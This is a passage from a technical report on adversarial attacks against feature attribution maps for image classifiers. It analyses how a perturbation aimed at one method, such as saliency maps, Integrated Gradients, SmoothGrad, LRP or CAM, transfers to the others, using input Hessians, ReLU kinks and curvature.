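# Do attacks on one feature attribution method carry over to others? Transfer, gradient smoothness and shared geometry

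## Attribution maps, attacks on them, and what counts as transfer

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. In an image classifier, the parts are pixels. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", an attribution method produces a heatmap of the same size, whose brightest pixels mattered most for that label. A user would expect those pixels to lie on the dog, not on the lawn behind it. The list of scores is called an attribution map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector with one entry per feature that splits the credit or blame for one prediction.

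An attribution attack is a small change to the input that alters the attribution map and leaves the prediction as it was. The photograph still looks like the same dog and the classifier still labels it "dog", but the heatmap now lights up the lawn. An attacker normally optimises the change against one attribution method, the source method. Transfer is the effect of that same altered photograph on the map from a different method, the receiving method. (Another family of attacks alters the model's weights and leaves the input alone.)

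### Attribution methods

Write $f(x)$ for the score that the model gives its predicted class at the input $x$, where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is about 150,000. The simplest attribution map is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, known as the saliency map:

$$\mathrm{SM}(x) = \nabla f(x)$$

Entry $i$ is the rate at which the class score rises when pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the value of the pixel itself:

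$$\mathrm{GI}(x) = x \odot \nabla f(x)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, the result for pixel $i$ is $x_i w_i$, which is exactly what that pixel adds to the score.

Deep networks are not linear, and their gradients can mislead where the score has levelled off. A feature may have pushed the score up to a plateau and yet have a gradient near zero once the score is there. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input:

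$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

Its entries add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the map accounts for the whole difference in score between the image and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages over a cloud of noisy copies of the input instead, which removes much of the speckle in a saliency map:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x + \eta)\big]$$

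In practice, both averages are computed as finite sums. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) used 50 gradients for each map and, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, set the noise level $\sigma$ to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. All four formulas contain the same function $\nabla f$, but they differ in where they evaluate it (at the input, along a line to it, or at random points around it) and in whether they multiply the result by the input.

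The transfer experiments use several other methods. Guided backpropagation sends the gradient backwards through the network but sets its negative components to zero at each non-linearity. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides relevance among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, repeating this until it reaches the pixels. Class activation maps (CAM) weight the internal feature maps of a convolutional network by their importance for the class and enlarge the result to image size, giving a coarse heatmap. Perturbation methods such as LIME need no gradient. LIME changes parts of the input, records how the output responds, and fits a simple linear model to those responses.

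These methods often give different maps for the same prediction, even without an attack. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A test of transfer therefore has to compare the receiving method's maps before and after the attack, rather than compare its map with the source method's.

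### The attack as an optimisation problem

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, gave the problem the form that most later work has kept. Let $g(x)$ be the attribution map and $D$ a measure of how much two maps differ. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) = \arg\max_c f_c(x)$$

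where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, so $\epsilon = 8$, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, allows every pixel to move by up to 8 levels.

Their algorithm computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the image, moves every pixel by half a level in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the allowed range. It repeats this 300 times, then returns the image with the largest $D$ among those of the 300 images that still get the original label. Because the algorithm applies the label constraint only at the end, the constraint does not affect the search steps.

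Ghorbani and colleagues tried three choices of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The mass-center attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Both are untargeted, meaning that any map far from the original will do. The third attack raises the scores inside a region that the attacker picks. In one example, it moved the map's focus from a truck to a cloud above it, while the classifier still labelled the picture "trailer truck". On 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the two untargeted attacks changed the maps far more than random noise did for three methods: saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that measures activations against a baseline. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

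A fully targeted attack aims at one complete map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose a target map $h^t$ and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \|g(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|^2$$

where $F$ is the network's whole output vector and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. In their main illustration the target is the map of a photograph of a cat, and the image they alter is a photograph of a dog. After a few thousand steps of gradient descent the dog has the cat's explanation. They repeated this on 100 images for each of six methods: the saliency map, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a variant of backpropagation with learned weights. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the output vector was of the order of 0.001.

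An untargeted attack transfers to a second attribution method if it changes that method's map. A targeted attack transfers fully only if it moves the second map towards the picture the attacker chose. A perturbation could easily disrupt the second map without making it look more like that picture.

The penalty on the output vector also answers part of an objection that Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise against much of this literature in *Rethinking Robustness*. The score of the predicted class can fall a long way without changing the label, and some change in the attribution map is then reasonable. They propose to call two inputs similar only if the score of the predicted class is also nearly the same for both. This matters for transfer because a drop in the class score could disturb two methods' maps at once, even if the methods had no weakness in common.

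### Why the attacker swaps ReLU for softplus

Both attacks need the derivative of something that already contains a derivative. For a saliency map and the targeted loss, the gradient of the first term is

$$\nabla_x \|\nabla f(x) - h^t\|^2 = 2\, H(x)\,\big(\nabla f(x) - h^t\big)$$

where $H(x)$ is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. Most image classifiers use the ReLU non-linearity, $\max(0, z)$, whose slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $z = 0$, where it does not exist. A network of such units is a patchwork of linear pieces, so (as long as $f$ is the raw score, before any softmax) $H(x)$ is zero inside every piece. The gradient jumps at the kinks between pieces, and those jumps are what the attacker wants to exploit, but inside a piece the optimiser receives a gradient of exactly zero and has no direction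 in which to move.

Gradient × input differs slightly. The derivative of its entry $i$ with respect to pixel $i$ is $\partial_i f + x_i H_{ii}$, and only the first term remains in a ReLU network. This term gives the optimiser information about the effect of rescaling pixels, but not about how to change the gradient's direction.

The standard remedy is to run the attack on a copy of the network in which a smooth function replaces each ReLU:

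$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the function's second derivative is positive everywhere, with a peak of $\beta/4$ at $z = 0$. Softplus and ReLU never differ by more than $(\log 2)/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ gives a close copy. The same $\beta$ appears in Dombrowski et al.'s bound on how far a map can change. After the search, the attacker feeds the altered image to the original ReLU network and computes the map there. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. both found that perturbations from the smooth copy work on the original.

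### Measuring the change in a map

Let $z$ be the map before the attack and $z'$ the map after it. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$1 - \frac{z^\top z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}$$

Cosine distance is 0 when the maps point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. It does not depend on the overall scale of the scores. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean. The subtraction matters when a method reports absolute values, because two unrelated maps can have a fairly high cosine similarity just from having only positive entries.

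Rank correlations use the order of the scores and ignore their size. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's is the share of pixel pairs that both maps put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In an image with tens of thousands of unimportant pixels, the order among those pixels can dominate either correlation.

Top-k intersection looks only at the most important pixels. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels before the attack and $T_k$ the set after it, the measure is

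$$\frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

For ImageNet, $k$ is usually 1,000, about 2 percent of the pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2 percent of their top pixels by chance.

This last measure is popular but rather harsh. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, point out that it penalises a score that shifts by one pixel as heavily as one that moves across the image. They instead count a pixel as a match if it lies close to a top pixel of the other map. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of small greyscale images, the overlap after a direct top-k attack on Integrated Gradients was around 40 percent by the strict count and above 90 percent with a tolerance of one pixel. When they showed people pairs of maps from flower photographs, about 70 percent of the answers agreed with a tolerant version of the measure.

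Numbers from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers define their measures and maps differently. Wang and colleagues use "top-k intersection" to mean the share of the total score that remains on the original top pixels, rather than a count. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values of the gradients and rescale each map to sum to one. In the attack code of Wang and colleagues, "saliency map" and "SmoothGrad" are both multiplied by the input, so the saliency map there is gradient × input. For defences, *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) lists earlier training methods that measure the change in a map by the sum of absolute differences, Pearson correlation or cosine similarity.

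### A floor and a ceiling for transfer

Let $A$ be the source method, $B$ the receiving method and $\delta_A$ the perturbation that an attack on $A$ produced. The transfer from $A$ to $B$ is

$$T_{A \to B} = D\big(B(x),\, B(x + \delta_A)\big)$$

This number means little by itself, because attribution maps change under almost any disturbance. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 levels, and on average fewer than 30 percent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods they tested. An experimenter who attacked one method, found 30 percent overlap in another and reported transfer might have measured only this general sensitivity to disturbance.

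So the floor for transfer is the change that random noise of equal size causes in the receiving method. It differs a good deal between methods. Kamath and colleagues applied random-sign noise to ImageNet photographs and measured the maps of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier:

| Method | Top-k intersection after noise | Share of new top pixels within a 3-pixel window of an old one |
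|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A transferred attack that left an overlap of 0.25 would have changed a saliency map much more than noise does, an Integrated Gradients map about as much, and an LRP map much less.

The ceiling is the change that a direct attack on the receiving method causes, at the same $\epsilon$ and with the same kind of objective. It also varies between methods. Wang and colleagues ran direct top-k attacks on an ImageNet classifier at four sizes of $\epsilon$ from 2 to 16 and reported the area under the curve of cosine distance. Dividing that area by the width of their logarithmic scale gives average distances of roughly 0.31 for the saliency map, 0.25 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for SmoothGrad. A transferred attack that causes a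 distance of 0.15 would therefore nearly reach the ceiling for SmoothGrad, but only about half the ceiling for the saliency map.

With the floor $N_B$ and the ceiling $C_B$ in hand, transfer fits on a common scale:

$$\frac{T_{A \to B} - N_B}{C_B - N_B}$$

The value is 0 if the attack on $A$ disturbs $B$ no more than noise does, and 1 if it disturbs $B$ as much as a direct attack. For example, if noise moves $B$'s map by 0.10 and a direct attack moves it by 0.30, a transferred attack that moves it by 0.20 scores 0.5.

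Both reference values are imperfect. The ceiling is only the best result that one optimiser found, so it can be too low for a method that is hard to optimise against, and transfer could then exceed 1. The floor depends on which noise is used. Random-sign noise changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, so its total size is at least that of any attack under the same $\epsilon$, which makes it a demanding comparison. But Kamath and colleagues found that on MNIST, adding a single random pattern to every image disturbed Integrated Gradients more than adding fresh noise to each image (an overlap of 0.59 against 0.75), while on a set of traffic-sign photographs the order was reversed. Noise can also change the prediction. In an example from Kiourti and colleagues, the model misclassified about half the copies with uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85 percent of those with noise of up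 to 0.06. A fair floor excludes misclassified copies, because the attack must also keep the label.

Some experiments instead compare the change in the receiving method's maps with the change in the source method's. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) does this and subtracts the similarity that existed before the attack, because the maps of two randomly chosen images resemble each other more under some methods than under others. Even with this correction, only a direct attack on the receiving method can show whether the perturbation failed to carry over or the receiving method's maps are simply hard to change.

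### Why transfer matters

An attacker may not know which attribution method the defender will use. Rieger and Hansen describe a defender who has several methods and either keeps the choice secret or picks one at random. The attacker could be a company that wants to hide a discriminatory hiring model from an auditor. If attacks transfer, secrecy gives the auditor little protection, and comparing two maps is a weak safeguard because the same altered input may have distorted both.

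Knowing the attribution method helps even attackers who don't have the model's weights. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacks image classifiers using only their predictions and attribution maps, but it builds each perturbation with the same attribution method it tries to fool. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) tests transfer between explanation methods on CLIP, a newer kind of model that matches images with text.

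Another reason is the amount of computation. A saliency map takes one gradient, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad take 50 each in the setup of Wang and colleagues. An attack of 50 steps needs 50 gradients against a saliency map and 2,500 against either of the others, and it has to differentiate through all of them. Wang and colleagues consider transfer a serious risk for this reason, since an attacker could attack the method that needs less computation and hope the attack also works on the one that needs more.

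Knowing whether attacks transfer also helps to establish whether the fault lies in the attribution method or in the network. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that it lies in the network, because the saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that sensitivity differs between the two. If they are right, a perturbation that changes the gradient's direction could also disturb other maps built from that gradient, by an amount that depends on where each method evaluates it.

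## How one perturbation changes several attribution maps

For a small perturbation $\delta$, a Taylor expansion gives the change in each method's map. Ghorbani and colleagues published the formula for the saliency map. The rest of the derivation and the worked example after it are this report's own calculations.

### The first-order change in each map

The saliency map is the gradient itself, so it changes by the input Hessian times the perturbation:

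$$\Delta \mathrm{SM} \approx H(x)\,\delta$$

For SmoothGrad, the perturbation shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the average of the Hessian over those copies takes the place of $H(x)$:

$$\Delta \mathrm{SG} \approx \bar H_{\mathrm{SG}}\,\delta, \qquad \bar H_{\mathrm{SG}} = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[H(x+\eta)\big]$$

Integrated Gradients has two parts that change: the factor in front of the integral and the path inside it. Write $b$ for the baseline and $\gamma(t) = b + t(x-b)$ for the path. The baseline stays where it is, so the path swings around it, and the point at $t$ moves by $t\delta$. The product rule then gives

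$$\Delta \mathrm{IG} \approx \delta \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f(\gamma(t))\,dt \;+\; (x-b) \odot \bar H_{\mathrm{IG}}\,\delta, \qquad \bar H_{\mathrm{IG}} = \int_0^1 t\,H(\gamma(t))\,dt$$

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) applies the same path shift and a similar product-rule split to its own method. That method replaces the gradient with weights that stay nearly equal across pixels unless a few gradients stand out.

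The first term of $\Delta\mathrm{IG}$ exists even in a linear model, where the saliency map cannot change. It is usually small. For example, if the baseline is black, moving a pixel of brightness 128 by 8 levels changes its score by about 6 percent through this term. The second term comes from the change in the gradient. Its factor $t$ gives almost full weight to curvature close to the image and almost none to curvature close to the baseline.

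The factor $x-b$ also limits transfer. With a black baseline, it is zero at every black pixel, so an attack that moves a saliency map's focus onto a black background adds almost nothing there in the Integrated Gradients map. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect without an attack. If black has the value 0, a map multiplied by the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

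Integrating by parts shows that the entries of $\Delta\mathrm{IG}$ add up to $\nabla f(x)^\top \delta$, the first-order change in the class score. An attack that holds the score constant therefore cannot change the total of an Integrated Gradients map and can only move attribution from some pixels to others.

### When two methods share a sensitive direction

Leave the input factor aside, and let $\bar H_A$ and $\bar H_B$ be the averaged Hessians of the source and receiving methods. The attacker wants a $\delta$ for which $\bar H_A\delta$ is large. If $\delta$ has a fixed Euclidean length $\epsilon$, the best choice is the direction $v_A$ that $\bar H_A$ stretches most, its top singular vector. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* proves this for any gradient-based map that is locally linear in the input. (Under a limit on each pixel, finding the best $\delta$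 is NP-hard.) The same perturbation changes the receiving method's map by $\epsilon\|\bar H_B v_A\|$, while a direct attack could reach $\epsilon\, s_{\max}(\bar H_B)$, where $s_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. So the share of the ceiling that transfer reaches is

$$\frac{\|\bar H_B\, v_A\|}{s_{\max}(\bar H_B)}$$

It is 1 if both methods are most sensitive to the same direction and 0 if the receiving method does not react to $v_A$.

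Random noise of the same length typically changes the map by $\epsilon\|\bar H_B\|_F/\sqrt d$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If a single direction accounted for nearly all of $\bar H_B$, this change would be about 1/390 of the largest possible change for an image with 150,000 values, and even a slight alignment between the two methods would stand out from noise. Real maps change a lot under random noise, so either many directions matter or the first-order approximation breaks down at the usual sizes of $\epsilon$, and probably both.

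If the Hessian is the same everywhere, as in a quadratic model, a perturbation changes the saliency map and SmoothGrad by exactly the same vector at any noise level. It changes the average gradient inside Integrated Gradients by half that vector, because the average of $t$ is one half. A large but constant Hessian would therefore make the gradient easy to attack and make attacks transfer. Transfer weakens when the Hessian differs between the regions that the source and receiving methods use.

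A large $\bar H_B\delta$ does not guarantee a distorted map. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the simple model $g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a smooth non-linearity, and find that every entry of its gradient changes by the relative amount $w^\top\delta\, g''/g'$. With $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, this amount grows with the number of pixels because many tiny changes add up. But every entry changes by the same factor, so the gradient keeps its direction (as long as the factor stays positive) and the cosine distance is 0. An attack therefore has to do more than rescale the map.

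### What a single kink contributes

In a ReLU network, where $H(x)$ is zero between kinks, the saliency map stays constant until $\delta$ moves the image across a kink. The averaged Hessians do not vanish in the same way, because the noise samples and the path can both cross kinks. Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad equals the gradient of a Gaussian-blurred copy of the model, which has an ordinary Hessian even if the original model does not.

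Take one flat kink with unit normal $n$. The function $f$ is continuous, so its slopes along the kink agree on both sides and the gradient can only jump along $n$. Call the jump $a\,n$. Let $s$ be the distance from the image to the kink, $\varphi$ the standard normal density, and $t^*$ the position at which the path crosses the kink. The changes are then:

| Method | Change in the gradient, or in the averaged gradient |
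|---|---|
| Saliency map | $a\,n$ or $-a\,n$, depending on the direction of crossing, if $\delta$ carries the image across; otherwise 0 |
| SmoothGrad | $a\,(n^\top\delta)\,\dfrac{\varphi(s/\sigma)}{\sigma}\; n$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $a\,(n^\top\delta)\,\dfrac{t^*}{\lvert n^\top(x-b)\rvert}\; n$ if the path crosses the kink; otherwise 0 |

All of these changes lie along $n$, and they point the same way when a perturbation crosses the kink, but their sizes differ. The saliency map changes by the full jump even if the image barely crosses the kink. SmoothGrad's change grows with the distance that $\delta$ moves the image across the kink, and it fades for kinks more than a few $\sigma$ away. Integrated Gradients is most sensitive when the path meets the kink at a shallow angle, because a small change in the path's direction then moves the crossing point a long way.

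A deep network has many kinks, and each method adds up the contributions of a different subset. Smilkov and colleagues plotted one pixel's partial derivatives in Inception v3, an image classifier, as they changed the image by an amount too small for a person to see. The derivatives swung widely, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly. An attack on the saliency map can exploit any kink within reach, and it transfers to another method if that method also gives the exploited kinks a lot of weight.

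### A worked example: the larger of two inputs

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ is a small ReLU network, because $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and its only kink is the line $x_1 = x_2$. Moving the input from $(1.02, 1.00)$ to $(1.00, 1.02)$ changes each feature by 0.02, or about 5 levels on the 0–255 scale, and leaves the output at 1.02.

| Method | Before | After | Cosine distance |
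|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.02, 0) | (0, 1.02) | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0.5, 0) | (0.52, 0) | (0.48, 0.04) | 0.003 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.006 |

The path from the baseline $(0,0)$ runs close to the kink for its whole length. Before the move it lies entirely on the side where $x_1$ is larger, and afterwards entirely on the other side, so the attack transfers completely. The path from $(0.5, 0)$ starts well inside the region where $x_1$ is larger. After the move it reaches the kink only at $t = 0.5/0.52 \approx 0.96$, so only the last 4 percent of it has the new gradient.

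For SmoothGrad, the first score is the probability that $x_1$ is the larger feature after noise is added, $\Phi\big((x_1-x_2)/(\sigma\sqrt2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the perturbation changes which feature is larger in about 6 percent of the noisy copies. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the map would move from (0.76, 0.24) to (0.24, 0.76), a cosine distance of 0.43, and with even less noise it would flip like the saliency map. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input range, so $\sigma = 0.2$ is at the upper end of that range for inputs between 0 and 1.

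In this example, transfer depends on how much of the receiving method's averaging region crosses the kink. The attack therefore transfers completely with one baseline and almost not at all with the other, even though the model, perturbation and attribution method are the same. Wang and colleagues illustrate a similar situation with a two-dimensional ReLU network, in which two neighbouring inputs lie on opposite sides of a ridge and the paths to them from the baseline can pass through very different gradients.

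How much the attack appears to transfer also depends on the measure. SmoothGrad's map barely changes direction, but its top feature changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Top-k intersection with $k=1$ would therefore show complete transfer to SmoothGrad and none to Integrated Gradients with baseline $(0.5, 0)$.

Methods that never compute a gradient also react differently from one another. Occlusion sets one feature to zero and records the drop in output. Its map flips completely, from (0.02, 0) to (0, 0.02), though the scores are tiny. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages each feature's contribution over all orders of switching the features on. It moves only from (0.52, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.52). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, includes a similar contrast for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$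 with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives one half to each feature.

The calculus also fails at one point in the example. Halfway through the move, the input is $(1.01, 1.01)$, and the path from $(0,0)$ lies exactly on the kink, where the gradient does not exist. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that methods of this type are well defined when the gradient is continuous, which ReLU and max functions do not guarantee. The first-order formula does not help there because $n^\top(x-b)$ is zero.

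An example with two features also understates what an attacker can do to SmoothGrad. Along a unit normal $n$, independent noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ regardless of the number of pixels, because the noise in different pixels mostly cancels out. The attacker's changes can all add up, moving the image by as much as $\epsilon\sqrt d$ along $n$ if $n$ spreads evenly over the image. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $d = 150{,}000$, that is nearly 8, compared with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. If the kink stays flat over such a distance, a direct attack could move almost the whole noise cloud across it. An attack on the saliency map gains nothing more from this kink once the image has crossed it, so it could transfer poorly to SmoothGrad even when a direct attack with the same budget would succeed.

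### Methods that coincide in ReLU networks

Some methods share more than kinks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that ε-LRP, the basic rule of LRP, equals the input times a modified gradient. The modified gradient replaces the slope of each non-linearity with the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1, and for an inactive one both are 0. So in a ReLU network, ε-LRP and gradient × input give the same map, up to the small constant ε that prevents division by zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already derived this for piecewise linear networks, on the condition that the bias terms receive their share of the relevance. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) restates it using a Taylor expansion, in which both methods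 give each feature only its own first-degree term.

Every attack on one of these two methods is also an attack on the other, so transfer should be complete. In practice, however, attackers search on a softplus copy of the network, where the two methods differ. Softplus is not zero at $z = 0$, so the ratio of its output to its input grows without limit near that point. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP maps of softplus and sigmoid networks concentrate on a few features and stop being meaningful. An attacker targeting ε-LRP would probably do better to attack gradient × input on the copy and rely on the equivalence of the two methods in the original network.

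Other LRP rules do not produce the same maps as gradient × input. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked a version that passes relevance only through positive weights and has a separate rule for the first layer. In the noise test by Kamath and colleagues, LRP scored far below gradient × input. Identical maps processed the same way would have scored the same, so either the LRP rule or the processing of the maps must have differed.

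The group is larger for ReLU networks without biases. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline then equals ε-LRP. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline also gives the same attributions, because scaling the input of such a network scales its output by the same factor, $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for positive $t$. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from the black image to the input, so its average equals its value at the input. The max function is a network of this kind, which is why Integrated Gradients from $(0,0)$ flipped together with the saliency map.

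Most real networks have biases, which make the agreement approximate. Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT close to Integrated Gradients in most of their tests, but not for an LSTM, a recurrent text model that multiplies internal signals together. They also prove that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion give the same result if the model is linear. A linear model has a constant gradient, so an attacker has very little to exploit. Agreement between two maps can therefore mean that the network is nearly linear near that input, in which case neither map is easy to attack.

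### SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, connect SmoothGrad to C-LIME, a variant of LIME that draws Gaussian samples $a$ around the input and fits its linear model by ordinary least squares. If both methods use the same noise, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then in expectation both give

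$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big)$$

When the noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ on every feature, the score of feature $i$ is its covariance with the output divided by $\sigma^2$. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which expresses the average gradient of a function under Gaussian noise in terms of the covariance between the noise and the function's values.

An attack on SmoothGrad should therefore transfer completely to C-LIME with the same noise, given enough samples. In the max example, C-LIME with $\sigma = 0.2$ would also change from (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53). A defender who chooses a method that only queries the model's outputs can still be relying on the gradient.

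In practice, the number of samples is a serious limit. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for the two maps to converge, but their datasets had only 2, 11 and 15 features. A least-squares fit for an image with 150,000 values must estimate 150,000 weights, so it needs at least that many samples. Their theoretical sample bound for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features, while the bound for SmoothGrad grows only with its logarithm. If SmoothGrad uses a few fixed noise draws, an attack could also exploit those particular draws, which C-LIME would not share.

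Standard LIME differs even more from the setting of the theorem. It turns features into discrete categories by default, weights samples by their distance from the input and often keeps only a few features. The theorem does not cover transfer to it.

### Local linear fits and where they stop

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the idea to eight methods. In their account, each method fits a linear model to the network around the input, and the methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. For SmoothGrad, the fit chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

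$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\big\|\nabla f(x+\eta) - w\big\|^2$$

and the best $w$ is the average gradient. Shrinking the noise to zero turns it into the saliency map. If the neighbourhood consists of darkened copies $\xi x$ instead, with $\xi$ uniform between 0 and 1, the fit gives Integrated Gradients from a black baseline. Restricting $\xi$ to values near 1 gives gradient × input. LIME, occlusion and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, switch features on and off and fit the model's outputs.

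On this view, a perturbation transfers between two methods if it changes the model similarly across both neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues computed maps for small networks trained on tabular data, including one that predicted life expectancy from 20 features. The maps fell into two groups. The saliency map and SmoothGrad formed one group, and the methods that multiply by the input or switch features off formed the other.

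Similar maps are weak evidence that attacks transfer more within each group than between groups. In the max example, the saliency map and Integrated Gradients from $(0.5, 0)$ point in exactly the same direction before the attack but are almost perpendicular afterwards.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: however well a linear fit works in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least the distance between the network and the best linear model. This explains why two correct maps can disagree at a single input. It does not show how the maps respond to a perturbation, because two fits can disagree and still change in similar ways.

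The framework does not cover guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT or LRP, which alter the backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function $f$. Both networks have the same input Hessian, so the Hessian cannot in general determine how such a map changes. The guided backpropagation map can still jump when a ReLU switches, so an attack that crosses a kink may well disturb it. But the jump need not lie along $n$, so there is less reason to expect a targeted attack to transfer than an untargeted one.

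Class activation maps fall outside the framework too, and here the formula itself is different. In the original form of CAM, average pooling and one linear layer follow the last feature maps $A_k$, so the weights $w_k$ for a given class are fixed:

$$\mathrm{CAM}(x) = \sum_k w_k A_k(x), \qquad \Delta\mathrm{CAM} \approx \sum_k w_k J_k(x)\,\delta$$

where $J_k$ holds the first derivatives of $A_k$ with respect to the image. No second derivative appears. The feature maps of a ReLU network change continuously with the image, so CAM cannot jump at a kink, and an attack that takes the image just past one can flip the saliency map and hardly move the CAM heatmap. A direct attack can still succeed if the first derivatives are large. Grad-CAM, a later variant, computes the weights from gradients of the class score with respect to the feature maps. In a network with the same final layers these weights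 are constant as well, but if further ReLU layers follow the chosen feature maps, the weights can jump and part of the saliency map's weakness returns.

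## Why a small step can turn the gradient: curvature and smoothness

The input Hessian gives the rate at which the gradient changes, but an attacker also has to keep the prediction the same. In Dombrowski and colleagues' geometric description, the attacker moves the image along a curved surface on which the prediction is constant, and the gradient turns as the surface bends.

### The gradient as the normal to a level surface

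Their attack holds the network's output almost constant, so the altered image lies very nearly on the level surface through the original image $x_0$:

$$S = \{\,p : f(p) = f(x_0)\,\}$$

A contour line on a hiking map is a level surface in two dimensions. For an image with 150,000 values, the level surface $S$ has 149,999 dimensions. The gradient is perpendicular to $S$ at every point, just as the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to the contour line. Moving along $S$ doesn't change the class score, but if $S$ bends, the gradient changes direction, and the saliency map changes with it.

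The theory uses the gradient scaled to length one, which is the unit normal of the surface:

$$\nu(x) = \frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

The scaling does not affect the pixels' relative importance. The principal curvatures $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{d-1}$ describe how fast $\nu$ turns as the image moves along $S$. On a sphere of radius $r$, they all have size $1/r$. On a cylinder of radius $r$, the curvature has size $1/r$ around the cylinder and 0 along its length, so $\nu$ turns only when the image moves around the cylinder.

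If $u$ and $v$ are two directions along the surface, and $D_u\nu$ is the rate at which the normal changes in direction $u$, then

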